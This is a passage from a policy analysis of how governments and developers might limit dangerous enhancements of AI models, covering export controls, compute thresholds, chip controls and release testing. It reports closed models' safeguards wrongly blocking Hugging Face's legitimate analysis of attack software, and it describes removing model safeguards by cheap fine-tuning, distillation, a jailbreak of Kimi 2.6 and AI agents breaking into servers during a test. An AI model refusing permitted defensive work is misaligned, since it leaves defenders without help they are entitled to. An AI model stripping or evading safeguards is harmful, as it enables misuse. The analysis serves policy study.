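Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control: the weights, particular outputs and access to the running model. Controls on weights are the easiest to justify legally, but they wouldn't affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights. They would mainly affect the developer's foreign researchers, including some of those needed to fix the model's safeguards.

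A model's outputs might also count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Just Security argues that this includes information written by a machine. A missile design is just as dangerous when it comes from a chatbot as when it comes from a leaked document. A provider could comply by blocking certain subjects, as Anthropic's classifiers already try to do. But the June letter named the models themselves and didn't identify any forbidden output.

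The dispute is mostly about whether access to a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a foreign national who sends Fable a prompt and reads the reply doesn't receive the underlying technology, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology isn't a "release" of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. BIS took a similar view of remote access to software in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

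The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to a release. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's readable source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, but BIS doesn't treat releasing object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is reasonable as law but weaker as a description of the risk, since Anthropic has accused companies of distilling Claude through tens of millions of exchanges.

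The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia, yet it restricted access for people from every foreign country. Its other legal basis, a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, is broader but doesn't define access as an export.

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority to regulate remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never decide whether the government had that authority.

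### Where controls could work for open-weight models

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only "at the right chokepoints". One reason for this limit is that US export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available.

Governments have few plausible points of control. They could require a company to get a licence before publishing a model's weights, while no one else holds them. They could restrict the chips that developers need to train leading models. They could also regulate companies that run the largest open-weight models for customers. None of these measures would stop someone from fine-tuning a small model they had already downloaded.

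In the United States, requiring a licence to publish would also raise a constitutional problem. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. It still considers restrictions on releasing open models a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which US courts rarely allow. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

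Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, and US law can't stop them from publishing. Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, but by mid-October it hadn't listed any for distillation. A listing would mainly restrict what others may supply to a company, and wouldn't by itself stop anyone from downloading its models.

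Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a source at a leading laboratory who said Chinese developers were still worried in November about a US ban. American businesses had campaigned against one. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that banning open models is a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have to reduce the risks. Such a requirement would be better than a ban or a complete exemption, though American regulators would find it hard to enforce against a company in China.

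China's government could do more, because it has authority over these developers before they publish. It has proposed new export controls that could cover AI models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a warning that Beijing could stop the supply of open models, rather than a decision to do so now. Such controls could keep future models from becoming public, but they couldn't recall models that are already public.

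### Why small training runs go unseen

Rules on computing power try to detect training through the hardware it needs. This works for pretraining a leading model, which occupies thousands of processors for months, but enhancements need far less. Take a fine-tuning job of 10²² FLOP, which is large for an outsider, on processors that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

1. One processor would need 10²² / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 7,000 hours.
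2. Eight processors, which fit in a single server, would take about 870 hours, or 36 days.
3. At $3 an hour for each processor, the job would cost about $21,000.

With 10²² FLOP, someone could train a model with 8 billion weights on about 200 billion tokens. Many useful or harmful modifications take much less:

| Training job | FLOP | Time on eight processors | Cost at $3 per processor-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
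| Safeguard removal in the earlier $1.60 example | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4 minutes | $1.60 |
| Fine-tuning Toolformer | 10¹⁹ | 52 minutes | $21 |
| The job above | 10²² | 36 days | $21,000 |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning | 10²⁴ | 10 years | $2.1 million |
| A run at the 10²⁶ threshold | 10²⁶ | 990 years | $208 million |

A rule that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover a job of 10²² FLOP, which is 10,000 times smaller. Lowering the threshold to 10²² would cover many ordinary commercial projects and still miss the first two jobs in the table. People could also avoid the rule by splitting a job among several cloud companies. For example, someone could train for nine days with each of four companies, moving the saved weights from one to the next, and each company would see only a quarter of the computation.

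A cloud company can see how many processors a customer uses and for how long, but this reveals little about what the customer is using them for. A server that is busy for 36 days could be fine-tuning a model for a bank, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. To tell these apart, the company would have to examine the programs or data, and many customers rent private machines to prevent that.

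Large-scale reinforcement learning is easier to notice because the model has to write many attempts at each problem before it can learn from them. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on a million problems, with 64 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt. The model writes 1.28 trillion tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so the total is

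8 × 10¹¹ × 1.28 × 10¹² ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

That would occupy 1,000 processors for about a month, and probably longer, since processors usually run less efficiently when a model is generating text. A cloud company would notice a customer of that size. But the work is easier to spread out than pretraining, because separate groups of processors can generate attempts independently and send back the results. If the work were spread across several data centres, a regulator would need to combine their records to see the whole run.

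### Identity checks and reports from cloud companies

Identity checks require a cloud company to establish who its customer is, as a bank does, so that investigators can trace a dangerous model to whoever paid for the hardware. The checks don't need to reveal what the customer is training. The US government proposed such checks for foreign customers in 2024, along with reports when those customers trained certain large models. A separate proposal would have required developers to report their own training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither proposal took effect.

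The November 2026 regulation goes further in one respect, as it aims to stop Chinese companies from avoiding chip controls by renting processors abroad, which BIS (2026) calls "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". Singh reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

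The regulation requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will give a company based in China, or certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's maximum speed. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting one job between them.

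Exporters are expected to keep records of how data centres check their customers, including who owns them. If a data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before sending the chips. A data centre also needs permission if, after delivery, it starts serving a restricted company above the limit.

The limit is very high for enhancements. At the speed used above, 750 processors would finish the 10²² FLOP job in about nine hours. They could run more than 900 such jobs in a year, or finish the reinforcement learning example in about 40 days. The regulation may slow the largest Chinese developers, but it wasn't designed to find someone fine-tuning on one server, and it doesn't apply to a criminal in a country outside the restricted group.

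A broader rule could require identity checks for every customer who rents even a few high-end processors. This would deter some people and help investigators after an attack, but it would also subject many students and small companies to checks. It would miss anyone with suitable hardware at home, and it would work poorly unless most countries adopted it, because customers can rent servers abroad over the internet.

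### Controls built into chips

Some researchers want the chips themselves to enforce limits. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a RAND working paper, describes two designs. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working after a set amount of processing unless its owner gets a new digital licence. Under the fixed set design, chips can exchange data at high speed only within a small group, which makes it hard to combine thousands of them for a large training run.

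A fixed set would not prevent the 36-day job, because it allows groups as small as eight processors in one server. Licensing could prevent it, but only if the licensing body asked owners what they were doing and could check their answers, because a count of operations alone would not distinguish a hospital from a malware developer.

Chips could also report roughly where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in 2025, proposed location checks for advanced chips sold abroad. These checks could expose smuggling but would reveal nothing about the training a chip performs.

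More ambitiously, chips could produce signed records of the programs they run, using the attestation described earlier for encrypted weights. An inspector could then check a developer's account of a training run against these records, ideally without seeing the data. Such a system could in principle distinguish training from answering questions and add up a developer's post-training across several sites.

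All these designs have to work on machines in their owner's possession. The TEE.fail attack described earlier suggests that current chips aren't secure enough for this. Manufacturers could build better protection into future chips, but people will keep using existing ones for years, and eight older processors are enough for a good deal of fine-tuning. Chip-based controls therefore suit agreements about large data centres, where inspectors can also check for tampering in person.

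### Proposals to cap post-training directly

The most detailed proposal for a direct cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its draft of November 2025, envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft sets these limits:

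| Amount of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed, but developers must report the run in advance and accept monitoring |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The separate cap on post-training matters because many existing models already exceed the limit for new ones. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 20 times what the draft would allow for a new model. Without the lower cap, developers could keep improving such models with runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower cap of 10²³ FLOP is about 0.5% of the computation used to train GPT-4, whereas the European Commission's threshold for new duties is a third of a model's original training computation.

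The cap would rule out the reinforcement learning example, which uses ten times as much computation as the cap allows. It would permit Toolformer's fine-tuning, which used one ten-thousandth of the cap, and removing safeguards would take far less computation than even the reporting level. Prompting and scaffolds involve no training, so the computation limits don't apply to them. MIRI designed the draft to prevent superintelligence, and it would be a poor tool against people who misuse today's models.

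To verify the limits, the coalition would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor its use. At the speed used above, 16 H100s take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about six months to reach 10²³. A violator could reach the cap on post-training with a cluster small enough that the draft doesn't require it to be declared, but the much larger runs that MIRI fears most would take far too long on such a cluster.

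The draft also bans some research, including work on more efficient training methods, because better methods would let developers achieve more within the same limits. If efficiency rose 16-fold in a year, the low end of MIRI's estimate, a result that now takes 10²³ FLOP would take about 6 × 10²¹ a year later, which is below the reporting level. Post-training alone may improve more slowly, but fixed limits would still weaken over time.

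This ban is the hardest part to verify, since a few people can develop an algorithm with little hardware. The draft relies on legal prohibitions, intelligence gathering, protection for whistleblowers and other checks on researchers. The ban would also restrict ordinary science, including methods that make AI cheaper for harmless uses. In the United States, it could conflict with the Constitution. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research as secret would be "a classic prior restraint", though Scher also worked on the draft agreement. But they find an administrative precedent in the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons.

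MIRI acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. The United States and China would have to let inspectors into some of their most valuable facilities, and each would worry that the other was training in secret. Countries outside the coalition could also attract developers, unless the members kept chips out of those countries.

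## How should release decisions allow for enhancements that cannot be stopped?

Before releasing a model, a developer should judge it by the most capable version that other people could plausibly make from it, and should leave a wider safety margin when publishing weights than when offering a hosted model. Laws, licences and chip rules affect few of the people who enhance a model cheaply, so the release decision is often the developer's last good chance to limit the danger.

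Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best enhancements available and adding a safety buffer for those not yet invented. They think a developer may need less testing and a smaller buffer if it keeps checking the model's capabilities after release and responds to what it finds.

### Testing with the best known enhancements

A developer that tests only the plain model learns little about what customers will build from it. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness but can score 99.9% with better memory features.

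The enhancements an evaluator should test depend on how the developer plans to release the model. For a hosted model without a fine-tuning API, the evaluator needs to test with good prompts, tools, scaffolds and plenty of computation per answer. If the provider sells fine-tuning, the evaluator should also try to train the model through that service. Before a developer publishes weights, the evaluator has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards and train the model further in dangerous subjects.

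Even a thorough test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because evaluators have limited time and only today's techniques, while outsiders can work on published weights for years. A developer can allow for this by treating occasional success as a warning. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and crossed the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

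A 10% success rate may sound harmless, but an attacker who can recognise a correct result can simply try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 65% for 10 attempts and 90% for 22. A developer that waited until the model succeeded most of the time would probably act too late.

### A worked safety buffer

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose also that later enhancements bring a compute-equivalent gain (the growth in training computation that would have the same effect) of 5 to 20 on some task. On that task, the enhanced model may perform like an unenhanced one trained with between

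5 × 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and

20 × 3 × 10²⁵ = 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If evaluators expect unenhanced models to become dangerous at this task at around 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer can divide that figure by the expected gain to see where protective measures should start:

| Assumed gain on the task | The model performs like one trained with | Protective measures should start at |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
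| 5 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 20 | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

With a gain of 5 or 20, the developer should already have protective measures in place for this model, even if it passed every safety test. The developer could wait to add them if the gain were 1.5, which is roughly what Davidson and colleagues found for chain of thought when they repeated their calculation.

These numbers illustrate how a buffer works and aren't a general forecast. The surveyed gains apply only to particular benchmarks and model sizes, so a model that matches a much larger one on a single test won't match it at everything. Developers also now build some techniques in before release, so outsiders can't gain from those a second time. But the old figures could be too low for today's larger models, which often benefit more from an enhancement.

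A buffer measured in FLOP therefore has a weak basis. Developers can set a better buffer using test results, as Anthropic did with its 10% rule, because tests can directly measure how well a model performs the dangerous task.

The buffer also has to cover the enhancements expected before the developer can next add safeguards. Anthropic informally estimates that enhancements triple efficiency each year. At that rate, a provider that re-tests a hosted model every six months needs a buffer of about 1.7, the square root of three, since it can add safeguards after each test. A developer that publishes weights can't add safeguards later, so it would need a buffer of 27 if people use the model for three years. Few developers would accept a buffer that large, and it overstates the added danger because newer models from other companies may well have overtaken this one by then. Still, a test result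 can be strong enough to justify hosting a model but not publishing its weights.

### What developers and the EU code require

Developers' safety frameworks include versions of these allowances, though companies revise the frameworks often. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says its tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model. It tests versions that rarely refuse, with the best scaffolds available. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework uses alert thresholds, which should give a warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind also aims to test models with suitable scaffolds.

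Anthropic's October 2024 policy had an unusually concrete rule for re-testing. It required a full new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods). Six months' worth of new fine-tuning and similar techniques also triggered one, even if nobody had retrained the model. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now relies on periodic risk reports.

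The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories promise to test with at least state-of-the-art techniques and to match what realistic attackers could do. They also promise a safety margin that allows for capability improvements after the assessment and for safeguards that fail. They must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

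The code covers all three allowances more explicitly than the company frameworks do, but it gives no figure for the margin, so two companies could both claim to follow it with very different margins. Its six-monthly updates are also more useful for hosted models than for models with published weights, because a developer that discovers a new danger in published weights can only warn people and be more careful with its next release.

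### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are of little use for judging a model whose refusals anyone can remove. To test gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI modified the larger of its two versions as a capable attacker might.

The team that tested gpt-oss assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train an equally good model from scratch. They trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, after which it refused almost none and kept its general ability. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make it as capable as possible in hacking and biology, giving it web browsing for the biology tasks. They left out AI self-improvement,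 the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they judged that gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and that a little more training wouldn't change this.

They compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's hosted o3 that didn't refuse. SecureBio, a non-profit, helped with a separate set of biology tests.

| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
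|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on the others | Generally the most capable, though often by little |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking tests | Worse | No substantial advance |

The model did well on written questions about biology but remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Taking the most common of several answers didn't help. OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, with no clear effect, since after similar training it did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. The reduction was much milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, so the result isn't strong evidence against data filtering.

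In deciding whether to release gpt-oss, OpenAI considered two questions, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to OpenAI's "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either biology or hacking. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

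OpenAI had outside experts, including METR, review the method before release, and adopted about half of their recommendations. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, so the comparison erred on the side of caution.

Comparing a model with those already public is a bigger problem when every developer does it. If each new release is only 5% more capable than the last by some measure, each can pass as a small addition, but ten in a row compound to a 63% increase. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit, as OpenAI had with its High level. That limit was fairly close in biology, where OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

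The study remains a good model for other developers. An outsider would need a lot of money and skill to do better with the techniques of the time. But it tested only known enhancements, so OpenAI still needed a buffer for those that came later.

### Staged release

If a provider underestimates what a hosted model can do, it can add a filter, retrain the model or switch it off, and the change affects every user. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could discover this because Claude runs on systems it oversees. The company banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

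The security company Mindgard got the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 to produce dangerous material and alerted its developer, Moonshot AI, but had heard nothing back when CBS News reported on the case. Moonshot could publish a corrected version, but anyone who preferred the old one could keep using it.

Mistakes in testing therefore do more harm when the weights are public, because an open model that passes a badly designed test spreads worldwide. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that some judgments about dangerous capabilities may be wrong because reliable ways to measure those capabilities are lacking.

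A developer can reduce this risk by hosting a model first and publishing the weights later, if at all. OpenAI staged GPT-2's release differently in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the full one in November. Hosting first lets the developer see how people use the model and gives outside testers time to examine it. But customers who can't change the weights won't reveal everything a downloader could do, so the developer still needs a worst-case test like OpenAI's before publishing the weights.

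Several recent proposals would make publication depend on risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of release, with openness based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests giving American companies legal permission to cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule once the models pass independent risk evaluations. The schedule would help people who build on these models, but it would also pressure evaluators to approve each model in time, so they would need clear authority to delay a release.

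China may be moving in a similar direction. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), the government is converging on a system in which developers would publish basic models freely and submit the most advanced ones for security review. The most sensitive models would stay inside China.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. CNAS reports that within a day it had displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for one kind of programming. Reports soon followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

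Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the text of an open letter of 24 July in which technology companies opposed restrictions. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026), 77 organisations signed it, and the list has since grown to more than 200. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort and that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to decline to sign.

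The signatories argue that open weights let universities, start-ups and public institutions build on advanced models without paying frontier prices. Customers can adapt the models to their own needs, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. More competition among developers also lowers prices.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They write that the original developer can't control weights once they are public, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think prohibition is the wrong response because attackers will use advanced AI anyway, and defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to attacks. They also argue that openness lets many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards, while outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, and relying on a few closed models creates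 single points of failure. They want testing and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", and ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States does and use it for military superiority or repression. In his view, that danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret.

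Amodei's second worry is that models could be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may increase this risk because developers can't easily add safeguards, monitor use or withdraw a model. But banning American businesses from using open-weight models wouldn't help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead, he supports tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

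He agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. But he thinks open weights are at least as likely to hinder work on safeguards as to help it, and to favour attackers over defenders. He worries most about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case.

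Both sides oppose a ban and agree that nobody can recall published weights. They differ mainly over how much evidence a restriction should require. If protections have to wait for demonstrated harm, the model that caused it will already be on thousands of computers. Amodei's requirement to test before release suits an irreversible decision better. However, a mandatory test could be used to keep out competitors if the standard is vague or only large companies can afford the testing.

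Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones, and many of the other signatories host or adapt open models. OpenAI and Google signed even though they also offer most of their best models only through their own services, so their signatures are somewhat stronger evidence that support for open weights extends beyond the companies that profit most from them.

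Other supporters of open weights question whether restrictions would work. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider's model controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems aren't inherently less secure than closed ones, and that penalising them at home would give other countries the lead.

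On 16 October, China's government proposed export controls that could cover the weights of its most advanced models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri sees the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open weights, and considers what it means for AI sovereignty, the ability of countries and companies to use AI without depending on a foreign supplier.

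Under the proposal, countries that build on Chinese open-weight models to avoid depending on the United States may end up depending on Beijing for the next version. Amodei's tests, which he says would have to be global, look a little more achievable if the proposal reflects concern in China about misuse, although the ministry may have commercial and strategic motives as well.

### What Hugging Face's investigation shows

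Supporters of open weights have a good example of defenders who needed them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face tried to use closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to analyze the attackers' software, the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it.

Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate a break-in. According to Nvidia's account in Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. This also meant it didn't have to send details of the break-in to an outside company.

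The case shows that a strict filter can keep a defender from getting a model's help during an attack. It is weaker evidence for publishing the weights of the most capable models, because a model that was already public was good enough for Hugging Face's needs. Vetted access could also have helped if the company had arranged it beforehand. Anthropic now aims to decide on applications for its Defense Access tier within two days, but that is a long wait in the middle of an attack. Organisations that may need such help should apply early or keep a suitable open-weight model ready.

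### How much time does withholding weights gain?

A developer that keeps its weights private delays access to similar abilities until someone else publishes a comparable model. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, while the leading American ones were hosted, so the gap between the two countries is a reasonable stand-in for the open-weight lag. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of the open-weight lag itself was shorter, at about three months.

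Both estimates predate Kimi K3, and other sources vary widely. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, while Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese AI founders put their country roughly two years behind. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) thought that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the open-weight lag. Three to seven months is a reasonable working assumption, but the lag could change quickly, especially if China restricts publication.

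An average can also hide large differences between skills. Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 on the programming leaderboard 37 days after Fable's release, yet Moonshot itself says K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. Defenders need to know the lag in the particular dangerous skill, which a general index doesn't measure.

People with little money may have to wait longer. At two bytes per weight, K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes. Holding it would take 70 processors with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost about $210 an hour to rent at $3 per processor. Compressing it to a quarter of that size would reduce the cost to about $54 an hour. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single gaming processor matched the performance of frontier models within about a year.

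Defenders can use the time before attackers get a comparable open-weight model to find and fix software flaws. According to R Street, Claude Mythos found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in two other widely used programs. Suppose a software company with early access to a model needs one month to find flaws in its software, one to fix them and two to get customers to install the update. It would finish three months early if attackers are seven months behind, but a month late if they are three months behind. Providers can help by giving defenders access as early as possible, and software companies can help by getting updates installed faster.

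A delay of a few months helps much less against biological threats. It might be long enough to improve the screening of DNA orders or prepare laboratories for an outbreak, but not to develop and distribute a new vaccine. A developer can't justify publishing the weights of a model that could help cause a pandemic on the grounds that a rival will probably publish something similar in seven months. The delay would still be useful, and the rival might also decide against publishing. But withholding the weights gains very little if comparable ones are already public.
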